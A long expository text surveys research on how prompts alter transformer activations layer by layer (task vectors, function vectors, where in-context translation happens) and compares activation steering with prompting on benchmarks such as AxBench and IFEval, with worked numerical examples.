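The attention equations isolate a prompt's effect only in the first layer, so researchers have to measure its effect in deeper layers. Cheng and Kriegeskorte gave models the same texts or pictures with two different instructions, then looked for a simple mathematical rule that turns one set of activations into the other.

### The same pictures under two instructions

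In one experiment, Cheng and Kriegeskorte paired 1,000 photographs with the instructions "Are there people in this image?" and "How many people are in this image?". Other pairs of instructions asked for the topic or emotion of 1,920 short stories, or for the scene or artistic style of 1,920 pictures. They tested three language models (OPT-2.7B, Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B) and three models that also take images (BLIP-2, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B). In every layer, they recorded the activation at the last input token, after which the model begins its answer.

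Let $X^A$ and $X^B$ be the tables of activations under the two instructions, with one row per item. The relative change is

$$\frac{\lVert X^B-X^A\rVert^2}{\lVert X^A\rVert^2},$$

the sum of all squared differences divided by the sum of all squared activations. Because the ratio uses squares, the early values of 0.0001 to 0.01 mean that activations move by about 1% to 10% of their length. Near the top, where the ratio is between 0.1 and 1, they move by 32% to 100%. The early change is therefore less negligible than the raw figures suggest.

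The small starting value is also partly a result of measuring at the last token. In the language models' prompt templates, that token is the same under both instructions, so it has the same input embedding. Apart from small effects of position, any difference there has to come through attention. The instructions' own tokens differ from the start, but the experiment doesn't measure them.

### Five maps of increasing flexibility

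Cheng and Kriegeskorte fitted five kinds of map from $X^A$ to $X^B$, each applying the same rule to every item. In this table, $x$ is an item's activation under the first instruction, and $a$ and $b$ are the average activations under the two instructions. The last column gives each map's approximate size for activations of 4,096 numbers.

| Map | Formula | What it adds | Numbers to fit |
|---|---|---|---|
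| Translation | $x+(b-a)$ | moves all items by the same vector | 4,096 |
| Rotation with uniform scaling | $b+c\,(x-a)Q$ | turns or mirrors the whole set and changes its size | 8.4 million |
| Scaling by axis | $b+(x-a)QD$ | stretches each axis by its own factor | 8.4 million |
| Affine | $b+(x-a)M$ | mixes the axes in any proportions | 16.8 million |
| Nonlinear | $b+g(x-a)$ | bends the space | 4.2 million |

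For each kind, they looked for the map $f$ with the smallest squared error $\lVert X^B-f(X^A)\rVert^2$. The best translation is simply the difference between the two averages. For the rotation, they subtracted the averages from both tables, multiplied the tables together and split the result by singular value decomposition:

$$(X^A-a)^{\top}(X^B-b)=U\Sigma V^{\top},\qquad Q=UV^{\top}.$$

Scaling by axis keeps this rotation and then finds the best factor for each axis separately. The affine map is fitted by ridge regression, which penalises large numbers in $M$, and the nonlinear map is a small trained network with 512 hidden units.

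They fitted each map on four fifths of the items and tested it on the rest, repeating this five times. Testing on held-out items matters because the affine map has 16.8 million parameters fitted to only about 1,500 stories, so it could match those stories and still fail on others. The nonlinear network has 512 hidden units, too few to reproduce every affine map, so its results are only a lower bound on what a nonlinear map could achieve.

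### Why a translation cannot regroup the items

Suppose each story is a point in two dimensions. When the instruction is to name the topic, stories that differ only in topic are 4 units apart horizontally, and stories that differ only in emotion are 1 unit apart vertically, so the points group by topic. An instruction to name the emotion should group them by emotion instead.

| Map | Distance between topics | Distance between emotions |
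|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1 |
| Add (3, 2) to every point | 4 | 1 |
| Rotate by 90° and double the size | 8 | 2 |
| Multiply horizontal values by 0.25 and vertical values by 4 | 1 | 4 |

A translation doesn't change distances because the added vector cancels out: $(x+v)-(y+v)=x-y$. Rotation doesn't change them either, and uniform scaling multiplies them all by the same factor. The stories can regroup by emotion only if the two axes are scaled by different factors.

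Even this works only if topic and emotion lie along separate axes. If two topics differ by (2, 2) and two emotions by (1, −1), scaling the axes by $p$ and $q$ turns these differences into $(2p, 2q)$ and $(p, -q)$. The first is twice as long as the second for any $p$ and $q$. An affine map can replace the two coordinates with their sum and difference, which separates topic from emotion, and then scale the two independently.

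### Most of the change, and the part that matters

Translation explained the largest share of the change in activations, especially in the early layers. The affine map added the next largest share, followed by rotation. Scaling by axis and the nonlinear map each added little. The gains beyond translation came mostly in the middle and late layers. OPT-2.7B, the oldest of the language models, relied less on translation in its early layers than Llama3 and Qwen3.

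The part that accounts for most of the change in activations may not be the part that determines the answer. Suppose every activation moves by the same vector of length 3, plus a vector of length 1 that differs from item to item and averages zero. The squared change averages 9 + 1 = 10, so the shared translation explains 90% of it, but all the differences between one item's change and another's are in the remaining 10%.

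Cheng and Kriegeskorte tested whether each map also reproduced the new grouping by comparing the distances between mapped activations with the distances expected for the second task. In the counting task, for example, a photograph of two people should be closer to one of three people than to one of nine. Translation and rotation can't improve this match. Scaling each axis separately improved it somewhat, and the affine map was the first to come close to the grouping under the real second instruction. The nonlinear map did slightly better.

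They then tested whether the maps could change the model's answers. While the model processed an item under the first instruction, they replaced the last input token's activation in one layer with its mapped version and let the model continue. For comparison, they also tried inserting the real activation from a run under the second instruction. These are some of LLaVA-OneVision's answers after the replacement at layer 22 of 28.

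| "Are there people?" | After translation | After rotation with uniform scaling | After the affine map | With the real activation for "How many people?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | two | two | two | two |
| no | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| yes | five | five | five | five |
| yes | two | two | 10 | 10 |
| yes | one | one | one | one |

Here translation often produced the right count. It did much worse when the first instruction was "What is the capital of France?", which the model answered with "Paris" for every photograph. Translation changed nearly all the printed answers to "two", although the real activations gave answers from 0 to 10. Rotation matched the real activation's number on five of the seven printed photographs. Adding a constant vector can apparently make the model answer with a number, but it can't specify a different number for each photograph. The count has to come from the photograph,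 and more of that information is probably available at the last token after a question about people than after a question about France.

Rotation improved the answers without changing the grouping. The later layers have fixed weights, so they respond to particular directions in the activations, and a rotation can turn existing differences towards those directions. Changing what the model writes therefore does not always require matching the distances between items. In Qwen3-VL, though, translation and rotation often left the answer as "yes, there are people", while the affine map more consistently produced a count.

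Across all the models and tasks, translation steered the answers substantially, and each more flexible map brought them closer to the answers given under the second instruction. A program scored the answers by checking for keywords, such as the right number or a synonym of the right emotion.

The maps depended little on the exact wording of an instruction, except in the early layers. Cheng and Kriegeskorte fitted maps using reworded versions of the second instruction and tested them on activations from the original version. For Llama3-8B on the stories, these maps worked almost as well as those fitted to the original wording in all but the earliest layers. For LLaVA-OneVision on artistic style, they worked almost as well only in the deeper layers. The differences in the early layers evidently reflect the words of an instruction more than its meaning.

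Cheng and Kriegeskorte studied only zero-shot instructions, without examples or soft prompts, and replaced activations in only one layer and at only the last input token. Their conclusion that prompting acts much like an affine map applies to a whole set of similar items at that position and doesn't describe how the model computes the change.

### Moving an embedding to a later layer

An experiment in the appendix of *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* tests more directly what the early layers add to a word's input embedding. The paper's steering method, activation addition, can use a vector that is the difference between GPT-2-XL's activations for "Anger" and "Calm" at layer 20. Adding this vector at the same layer, at ten times its original size, makes the model's text angry. The experiment checks whether the two words' embeddings alone would have the same effect. If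 so, the first 20 layers would contribute nothing essential to the vector.

They recorded the difference at three depths and added it at layer 20 each time.

| Where they recorded the difference | Effect at layer 20 |
|---|---|
| Before layer 0 (the raw embeddings) | very little anger, if any |
| Before layer 2 | angry in some samples, friendly in others |
| Before layer 20 | clearly angry |

Two layers of processing were therefore enough to make the difference partly usable at layer 20. The researchers concluded that layers 0 and 1 do a substantial part of the processing that makes it usable.

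This conclusion is weaker because the vectors differ in length. Activations in GPT-2-XL are much smaller in the early layers than at layer 20, with a large jump between layers 0 and 2. Multiplying every difference by ten leaves the embedding difference much shorter than the others, so it may have failed because it was too weak rather than because it pointed in the wrong direction. Rescaling all three to the same length would help show which explanation is right. The researchers also judged the anger by reading samples rather than by scoring them numerically.

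In a related experiment in the main text, the researchers recorded a vector for the word "weddings" at different layers and added each one at the layer where they had recorded it. The vector had an effect even at the first layer, where it is little more than the word's embedding, so an embedding can steer the model if it enters there. The effect was strongest at layer 6, where over 90% of the texts mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without the vector. Together, the two experiments suggest that an embedding contains enough to start a change of topic or mood, but needs some processing before the later layers can use it.

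### A task in a single activation

An instruction or a set of examples occupies many positions, but much of its effect can pass through a single activation. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used few-shot prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", which the model should continue with "Yellow". They extracted the task in three steps:

1. They replaced "Corn" with an unrelated word such as "Plum", so that the recorded activation would not depend on the question they wanted to ask.
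2. They ran the model on the examples and recorded the activation at the last arrow after layer $L$. This is the task vector.
3. They ran the model on "Corn →" alone, without any examples, and replaced the arrow's activation after layer $L$ with the task vector.

If the model now writes "Yellow", the task vector has told it to name a colour, and the word "Corn" has supplied the rest.

Hendel and colleagues tested 18 simple tasks, including translation, antonyms, plurals and capital cities, on seven open models with 2.8 to 30 billion weights. With the task vector, the models kept about 80% to 90% of the accuracy they had with the full prompt. Without examples or a vector, they reached only 10% to 20%.

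The replacement worked best in the middle of the network, at a similar depth in models of different sizes. This makes sense because the arrow's activation must first encode the task from the examples, and enough layers must then remain to apply the task to the new word. In a late layer, the activation may already contain the answer for "Plum".

The vectors for a task were fairly stable across prompts. Hendel and colleagues made 50 vectors for each task in LLaMA-7B, using different examples and different unrelated words each time, and vectors for the same task lay closer together than vectors for different tasks. When they converted some vectors into scores for the vocabulary, the highest-scoring words included "English" for French-to-English translation and "capital" for capital cities, although neither word appeared in the prompts.

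Hendel and colleagues also tested whether the model relies on this activation when the examples are still in the prompt. They gave LLaMA-7B examples of one task and inserted the task vector of another.

| Task in the examples | Task of the inserted vector | Accuracy on the first task without the vector | Accuracy on the second task with the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter of the alphabet | Change to a capital letter | 92% | 77% |
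| Last item in a list | First item in a list | 95% | 78% |
| Past tense | "-ing" form | 96% | 95% |

The model mostly did the task of the inserted vector, even though the later layers could still attend to examples of the other task.

All of these tasks have one-token answers. Hendel and colleagues say longer answers and more complex tasks may need more than one vector. They do not explain how the vector forms, but *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that it is a linear combination of the examples in the prompt.

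### The attention heads that carry the task

Hendel and colleagues replaced the whole activation, which may contain much besides the task. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), Todd, Li and colleagues tried to isolate the parts of the network that put the task into the activation.

They first averaged the output $\bar a$ of each attention head at the last token over many prompts for the same task. Then they shuffled the answers in the examples, so that a prompt might claim that the capital of Japan is Santiago. Such a prompt no longer shows the task clearly, so the model gives the right answer a lower probability. They inserted one head's average output into the run on the shuffled prompt $\tilde p$ and measured how much the probability of the right answer $y$ recovered:

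$$\text{score}(a)=P(y\mid \tilde p,\ a:=\bar a)-P(y\mid\tilde p).$$

If the probability rises from 5% to 20%, for example, the head scores 0.15.

A few attention heads had high scores on many tasks. The function vector for a task is the sum of these heads' average outputs on that task. When Todd and colleagues added this vector to the residual stream during runs on other prompts, the model performed the task. Hendel and colleagues had instead replaced the existing activation.

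Researchers still use this method and are looking for better ways to find the heads. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) avoids the many separate insertions by choosing heads according to how far their outputs deviate from those an average attention pattern would predict. When the researchers repeated the selection on different sets of prompts, 7 to 10 of the 10 heads stayed the same.

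Attention heads may do more than put the right task into the activation. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, distinguish heads that move the activation into a region associated with the task from heads that rotate it within that region towards the right answer. This resembles the results with LLaVA-OneVision, where shifting the activation made the model answer with a number and rotating it helped the model give the right number.

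The distinction between recognising a task and learning one comes from Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*. They found that models can recognise a familiar task from examples even when the labels are wrong. This ability did not improve with larger models or more examples, but the ability to learn a new relation between inputs and labels improved with both. Examples can therefore serve both purposes, which partly answers the question that Brown and colleagues left open about GPT-3.

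### When the model no longer needs the instruction

If a task vector contains everything the later layers need, a model should be able to stop attending to its prompt partway through its layers. Sia, Mueller and Duh (2024) tested this on translation between English and French in *Where does In-context Translation Happen in Large Language Models*. They let the model attend to the instruction and five examples only before some layer $\ell$. From that layer onwards, they set the attention scores of those positions to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into weights of zero. The model could still attend to the sentence it had to translate.

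They repeated this for every possible $\ell$ and found the same three phases in each model. When the block began in the early layers, the BLEU score was close to zero. In the middle layers, starting the block one layer later could raise the score by more than 20 points. Beyond those layers, starting it later made little difference, so the model had apparently recognised the task and no longer needed the prompt.

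| Model | Layers | Layer after which the prompt was hardly needed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 32 | about 25 |
| BLOOM 3B | 30 | about 15 to 20 |
| LLaMA-7B | 32 | about 14 into English, 18 into French |

The chat version of LLaMA-7B reached this point at about the same layers as the original, so instruction tuning did not seem to make recognition happen earlier. However, when attention to the examples was blocked at an early layer, the chat model did better if it could still attend to the instruction.

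The models needed access to the sentence itself through more layers than they needed access to the prompt. When Sia and colleagues blocked attention to the whole input from some layer onwards, GPT-Neo and LLaMA never fully reached their normal scores. In another test, they switched off all attention in one layer at a time. In LLaMA-7B, this did the most damage at about layers 15 to 18, close to where recognition took place, while many late layers could lose their attention without much effect.

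These are old and fairly small models, and translation may be easier to recognise than other tasks. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025) report a similar pattern across a range of tasks in *From Compression to Expression*. In the earlier layers, the activations for different prompts with the same task become more alike, and task vectors taken from successive layers work increasingly well. Later layers spread the activations out again as the model prepares its answer.

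### Whether instructions and examples lead to the same vector

Most work on task vectors uses examples rather than instructions. The instruction "Map a country to its capital city" should give the same answers as a list of countries and capitals, but the model may process the two prompts differently. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) compared function vectors from both kinds of prompt.

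They had a large Llama model write instructions for about 50 of Todd and colleagues' tasks, and kept the five best instructions for each task. An instruction has no labels to shuffle, so they replaced it with random text, ordinary prose or an instruction for another task. They then scored the heads as before, summed the average outputs of the best 20, and added the result about a third of the way through the network.

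Vectors from instructions raised accuracy on questions without any prompt from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. These vectors mostly came from different attention heads than the vectors from examples. The 20 best heads for instructions and the 20 best for examples shared only 7 heads in the two Llama-3.2-3B models, and only 4 in the two Llama-3.1-8B models.

Four shared heads out of 20 is more than chance would produce, since two random sets of 20 from Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads would share 0.4 on average. The mechanisms therefore overlap. The shared heads tended to lie in later layers, where their average outputs for instructions and examples were also more similar. The model may process the two kinds of prompt differently at first and somewhat more similarly in later layers.

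Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either one. Davidson and colleagues take this as evidence that the vectors contain complementary information. For some models, though, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so some of the gain must come from a stronger push in one direction.

Attention heads found with instructions were more useful for building vectors from examples than heads found with examples were for building vectors from instructions. The instruction heads also had lower individual scores, which suggests that the model's response to an instruction is spread over more of the network. In models without instruction tuning, the heads found only with instructions were several layers deeper on average than those found only with examples. After tuning, both were at almost the same depth.

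Tuning may partly strengthen a mechanism the model already has for carrying out a task. When Davidson and colleagues took instruction vectors from tuned models and added them to the untuned versions, accuracy rose substantially in three of the models, in some cases almost to the level of the tuned model. In the Llama-3.2 models, however, the vectors had little effect or lowered accuracy slightly.

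The tasks were simple, and the method covers only a small set of heads. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that a common representation might exist in a form that function vectors don't capture.

### What the early layers contribute

The evidence suggests that the task is not yet determined in the early layers, at least at the positions where the model processes the text and writes its answer. If it were, the models Sia and colleagues tested could have translated without attending to the prompt in the middle layers, but they could not. Task vectors also worked best when taken from the middle of the network. The early layers could still affect the task by starting a small difference that the later layers enlarge.

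The later layers enlarge the early difference, but the middle layers also have to collect more information from the prompt. When Sia and colleagues blocked attention to the prompt after a few layers, the models failed to translate, although the prompt had already slightly changed the activations of the sentence. If amplifying that difference were enough, the models should still have translated. The steady growth that Cheng and Kriegeskorte measured therefore probably includes both amplification and information that arrives layer by layer.

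The early layers may convert the instruction's words into a form that the middle layers can use, and attention heads in the middle layers may then carry the result to the positions where the model uses it. The conversion in the early layers would explain why two layers of processing made the difference between "Anger" and "Calm" more usable, and why early activations depend more on an instruction's wording.

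Early modulation helped the image networks of Thorat and colleagues because a small hidden layer lost information that later steps could not recover. In a transformer, an instruction can take effect later, because the middle and late layers can still attend to the positions of the text.

Some inputs don't need the middle layers in this way. The vectors that Tarasov and colleagues trained to reproduce a text worked mainly through attention in the first several layers. Those vectors were trained directly for one output, whereas the network has to interpret the words of an instruction first.

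The model could, however, encode the task in early layers at the instruction's own positions and copy it to the rest of the text only in later layers. None of these experiments rules this out, because they measure or change activations at later positions, or block attention to the prompt altogether. One could test it by giving a model many wordings of the same instruction and finding the layer at which the activations at the instruction's last word become similar. If that happened well before the middle layers, the model would have encoded the task long before it showed in the text's own activations.

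## Activation steering compared with prompting

A prompt changes a model's answer by changing its activations, so one can also change the activations directly, without the prompt. Activation steering usually does this by adding one fixed vector, a much simpler change than a prompt makes. In early experiments, such a vector could control a text's topic and mood. When researchers later compared steering with prompting on the same tasks, prompting usually worked better. Newer steering methods have caught up, partly by reproducing what prompts do.

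### From one pair of prompts to an average of many

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* describes a method called activation addition. It takes the difference between two contrasting prompts' activations at the input of layer $l$, multiplies it by a coefficient $c$, and adds the result at the same layer while the model processes the user's text. The shorter prompt is padded because both must have the same number of tokens.

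In one example, the researchers subtracted GPT-2-XL's activations for a blank prompt from its activations for "weddings" and added the resulting vector at layer $l=16$ with coefficient $c=1$. They sampled 300,000 web documents, half of which contained words such as "bride" or "marriage", and measured the probability the model gave to their sentences. With the vector added, the model gave sentences about weddings a higher probability and predicted other sentences about as well as before. The tokens whose probability rose most were mainly related to weddings.

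They also argue that steering might produce behaviour that no prompt can. Suppose a model has learned to imitate eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians. Its training text contained no eloquent mathematics, so the model may give it a low probability after any prompt, while steering could perhaps activate eloquence and mathematical ability at once. This is only a thought experiment, and a learned input can also combine skills that never occurred together in training. For example, Petrov and colleagues' prefix made their model sort numbers and then add 1.

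A vector from a single pair of prompts contains every difference between them, including accidental ones. The difference-in-means method averages over many pairs. If $a_L(x,y_+)$ is the activation at layer $L$ for input $x$ with an answer that shows the wanted property, and $a_L(x,y_-)$ is the activation with an answer that doesn't, the vector is

$$v=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y_+,y_-)\in D}\big[a_L(x,y_+)-a_L(x,y_-)\big].$$

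Suppose the first number in an activation tracks politeness and the second tracks the topic. If the activations within two pairs of examples differ by (2, 1) and (2, −1), the average difference is (2, 0), so the politeness difference remains and the topic difference cancels out. When the examples are not paired, one can subtract one group's average activation from the other's.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

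A vector that works on average can still fail on many inputs. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested difference-in-means vectors on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, both now several generations old, using 40 sets of two-option questions, mostly about personality and attitudes. For each question, they added $\lambda v$ at the last token, with seven values of $\lambda$ from −1.5 to 1.5, and recorded the model's score for the option that shows the trait minus its score for the other option. They fitted a straight line to these differences against $\lambda$ and called its slope the steerability.

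This table shows three of the seven values of $\lambda$ for two invented questions.

| | $\lambda=-1$ | $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=1$ | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Question 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Average | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 0.5 |

The average slope is positive, although the slope for the second question is negative, meaning the vector has the opposite of its intended effect there. The model would still choose the trait option on that question at all three settings, so a negative slope doesn't always mean the answer changes.

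In several of the 40 sets, Tan and colleagues found negative slopes for almost half the inputs. This was partly because the vector's effect depended on which letter marked the option showing the trait. In one set the vector worked better when that letter was "B", and in another when it was "A". The examples used to build each vector were already balanced between the two letters, so balancing them doesn't solve the problem. In some sets the letter and the choice of "Yes" or "No" explained much of the variation, but in others most of it remained unexplained.

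The steering vectors usually still worked when a different system message or user instruction came before the question, though less well on average. They transferred best when the unsteered model behaved similarly under the original and new prompts. That is a drawback because people mostly want to steer a model towards behaviour it doesn't already show.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports two warning signs that predicted less effective steering and can be checked before using a vector. The first is low cosine similarity between the individual differences and their average. In the politeness example, each difference has a similarity of 0.89 with the average. If the differences were (1, 3) and (1, −3), the average would still point purely towards politeness, but the similarity would be only 0.32. The second is poor separation between the activations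 of the two groups of examples.

### A common test for prompting and steering

Tan and colleagues measured the scores of single answer tokens. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested longer answers and compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning. They used the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B and steered at two layers of each. For each layer, they tried to bring 500 different concepts into answers to unrelated instructions. A concept might be the Golden Gate Bridge or a certain kind of error in computer code.

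For each concept, the training data consisted of 72 responses that contained it, written by GPT-4o-mini, and 72 ordinary responses. In the test, the model answered ten general instructions in up to 128 tokens each. A judge model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept ($s_1$), for relevance to the instruction ($s_2$) and for fluency ($s_3$), and the total score was the harmonic mean:

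$$S=\frac{3}{1/s_1+1/s_2+1/s_3}.$$

Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero, as happens when a model only repeats "Golden Gate Bridge". Wu and colleagues tried each steering method at 14 strengths per concept, chose the best strength on five instructions and reported its score on the other five. For prompting, they had a language model write an instruction for each concept and placed it before the user's instruction.

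The scores below are averages over the two layers of each model.

| Method | What it changes | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | the input | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT | activations, by a trained low-rank change | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts only) | all weights | 0.68 | not tested |
| LoRA | weights, by a trained low-rank change | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 | activations, along one trained direction | 0.57 | 0.52 |
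| Difference in means | activations, by one computed vector | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder | activations, by one dictionary vector | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Prompting was clearly ahead only with the larger model, which presumably follows instructions better. Difference in means did no better with the larger model than with the smaller one. In the activation-addition experiments of 2023, the ranking was reversed with OPT, an older model from Meta. Steering lowered OPT's toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112, while a prompt raised it to 0.200, according to figures the researchers took from an earlier study. How prompting compares with steering evidently depends on how well a model follows instructions.

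Wu and colleagues count LoReFT as fine-tuning, but it leaves the weights frozen and changes activations while the model runs, so it is activation steering by the definition used here. On the smaller model it did as well as prompting. Difference in means therefore scored low because of the particular vector it uses, not because changing activations works poorly in general.

Difference in means also did very well at the benchmark's other task, detecting whether a text contains a concept. In Wu and colleagues' tests, its vectors averaged 0.942 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, slightly better than asking a model. A linear classifier trained on activations scored 0.940 at detection but only 0.10 at steering. A direction that can be used to detect a concept in a text evidently does not always make the model write about it.

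Every steering method made answers less relevant to the instruction as its strength increased. At the earlier layers, the concept also became less prominent beyond a certain strength.

A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Another program labels each vector, and one can steer with the vector whose label fits the goal. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench was unfair to this method. When they used supervision to select and label the vectors, the method came close to LoRA's score on the benchmark. Wu and colleagues had already suspected that poor labels were part of the problem.

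### Recording activations just before the behaviour

The activations used to build a steering vector may matter as much as the formula used to compute it. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) changed only the text and the position at which they recorded activations. They steered Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B towards 20 targets, including mentioning an ordinary thing such as coffee, answering in a certain style, refusing, and giving readable nonsense.

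For an emoji-heavy style, the source text could be an instruction to use many emojis followed by a question, the same text with an emoji-filled answer added, or the answer alone. The table gives the average share of outputs that showed the target behaviour and were still readable.

| Source text | Activation at the last token | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question | 47.6% | 33.3% |
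| Instruction, question and answer | 24.8% | 42.6% |
| Answer alone | 21.6% | 19.8% |

The best source contained no emojis. At its last token, the model has read the instruction and is about to follow it, so the activation probably contains what it needs to start the behaviour. After the answer, the activation may mainly reflect what the text already contains. The task vectors of Hendel and colleagues fit this explanation because they came from the arrow just before the answer.

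Averaging activations over an answer can still work, because a model in the middle of an emoji-heavy answer is also about to write more emojis. To separate having shown a behaviour from being about to show it, Ye and colleagues used 16 tasks in which the behaviour ends with the answer. In one, the model reads "big" and has to write the antonym "small". Vectors recorded just before "small" worked far better than vectors averaged over a text that already contained it.

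They also tested this explanation on the style and topic vectors. They computed a main direction from activations recorded just before the behaviour and removed it from the vectors that came from answers. The success rate of vectors from instruction, question and answer fell by 8 to 22 percentage points, so part of their effect came from that direction.

An activation recorded just before the behaviour also contains information about the current sentence. One source text for the target "dog" ended with "During the week, I feel less stressed with my", after an instruction and examples that made "dog" the natural next word. To remove the information about the sentence, Ye and colleagues ran the model on only the last question and the unfinished answer, and subtracted the resulting activation. For Gemma, averaging the activations without subtraction gave a success rate of 28.8%. Subtracting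 activations from ordinary contrasting examples raised it to 60.1%, and subtracting those from the matching endings raised it to 86.3%. The other two models, Llama and Qwen, improved in the same order, reaching 54.6% and 72.5%.

These percentages are optimistic because they come from the best combination of layer and strength for each method. The early activations still outperformed the answers alone when Ye and colleagues chose the settings on separate questions.

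Their results may also help explain why difference in means scored poorly in AxBench. Wu and colleagues built those vectors from whole responses that already contained the concept, although the instructions had not asked for it. That is close to the weakest source in the table. Repeating AxBench with activations recorded just before the concept would show how much of the gap this choice of source explains.

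### Copying a prompt token by token

Even a well-chosen vector differs from a prompt if it shifts every token by the same amount, because a prompt's effect varies from token to token. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured this effect. They had a model write a response with a steering prompt, reran it on the same response without the prompt, and took the difference in activations. In Llama-3.2-3B, a prompt that asked for flattering agreement changed the activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others. This variation is expected from the attention equations, since the attention a prompt gets depends on the query at each position.

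They copied this pattern with a formula that keeps one direction $z$ but adjusts the strength to each activation $A_i$:

$$A_i'=A_i+\alpha\,\max(0,\;w\cdot A_i+b)\,z.$$

Training determines $z$, $w$ and $b$, and the user sets the overall strength $\alpha$. If $w\cdot A_i+b$ is 3 at one token and −2 at the next, the first activation moves by $3\alpha z$ and the second stays the same. Heyman and Vandeputte trained $z$, $w$ and $b$ either to reproduce the activations under the prompt or to make the prompted response likely. They applied the formula in one layer or in every layer, with separate parameters for each layer.

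For personality traits, the steering strength was adjusted until the answers were as coherent as those from a prompt. A judge then scored how strongly the answers showed the trait. The figures are averages over three undesirable traits: malice, flattery and making up facts. All the steering methods in this table except difference in means were trained to reproduce the prompted activations.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
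|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Same strength at every token, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Adjusted strength, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Same strength at every token, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Adjusted strength, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Adjusting the strength helped when only one layer was steered. When all layers were steered, it made little difference, and on the smallest model the constant vectors did better. Much of the improvement over difference in means came from training the vectors and steering more layers. Later layers may also compensate for a constant vector. When Heyman and Vandeputte added a single constant vector at one layer, it made that layer's activations less like those produced by a prompt, but made the activations a few layers later more like them.

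The results were more mixed on IFEval, a test of formatting instructions that a program can check. The next table shows the share of instructions the models followed. The steering methods in the table were trained to make correct responses likely, which mostly worked better on this test than training them to reproduce the activations.

| Method | Phi-3-mini | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
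|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction, no steering | 11.9% | 10.6% | 6.8% | 11.4% |
| Same strength at every token, one layer | 11.6% | 10.7% | 19.0% | 13.4% |
| Adjusted strength, one layer | 62.8% | 54.9% | 62.7% | 66.1% |
| Adjusted strength, all layers | 69.0% | 68.7% | 61.1% | 71.9% |
| Prompt | 72.5% | 66.8% | 61.8% | 85.7% |

Prompting did best on Phi-3-mini and Gemma-2-9B, where it led by almost 14 points. On Mistral-7B, constant vectors in every layer reached 69.2%, the highest score without a prompt. Five of the 12 types of instruction include a detail that varies, such as the number of sections the answer should have. One trained direction for "several sections" can't encode whether the user wants two or three. With these five types excluded, adjusted steering in all layers beat prompting on three of the four models. But some other formats were also hard to reproduce by steering,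 which suggests that a prompt for them changes activations in more than one direction.

Adjusted steering in all layers outscored prompting on the layer-20 tasks of AxBench, where simpler vectors had done very badly. It scored 0.87 with Gemma-2-2B and 1.12 with Gemma-2-9B, compared with 0.73 and 1.08 for prompting. The gain came from answers that included the concept more strongly, but with the smaller model they also became noticeably less relevant to the instruction.

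### One shifted token in place of one added token

Trained steering can imitate a prompt closely. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) proves that steering and prompting can have exactly the same effect within one attention head. It compares adding a prompt token $p$ after the user's text with adding a vector $r$ to the activation of the text's last token $t$.

Let $a_t$ and $a_p$ be the exponentials of the two tokens' attention scores, and let $v_t$ and $v_p$ be their values. The shifted token gives the same output as the two tokens together if the exponential of its attention score is $a_t+a_p$ and its value is the weighted average $(a_tv_t+a_pv_p)/(a_t+a_p)$.

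| Position | Exponential of the score | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Last text token, unchanged | 2 | 1 |
| Added prompt token | 6 | 5 |
| Last text token, shifted | 8 | 4 |
| One other text token | 8 | 0 |

With the prompt token, the output is $(2\cdot1+6\cdot5+8\cdot0)/16=2$. With the shifted token instead, it is $(8\cdot4+8\cdot0)/16=2$.

The shift $r$ changes both the key and the value, so the two requirements could conflict. The theorem avoids this by assuming a direction $z$ that changes the score but not the value. If $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are the head's query, key and value matrices and $h$ is the activation at the position that attends to the others, the condition is

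$$W_Vz=0\qquad\text{and}\qquad(W_Qh)\cdot(W_Kz)\neq0.$$

The required shift is then

$$r=\frac{a_p}{a_t+a_p}\,(h_p-h_t)+c\,z,$$

where $h_p$ and $h_t$ are the activations of the two tokens. The first term produces the right value. The number $c$ is chosen so that the score divided by $\sqrt m$, where $m$ is the length of a key, rises by $\log\frac{a_t+a_p}{a_t}$. In the example this is $\log 4$, or about 1.39.

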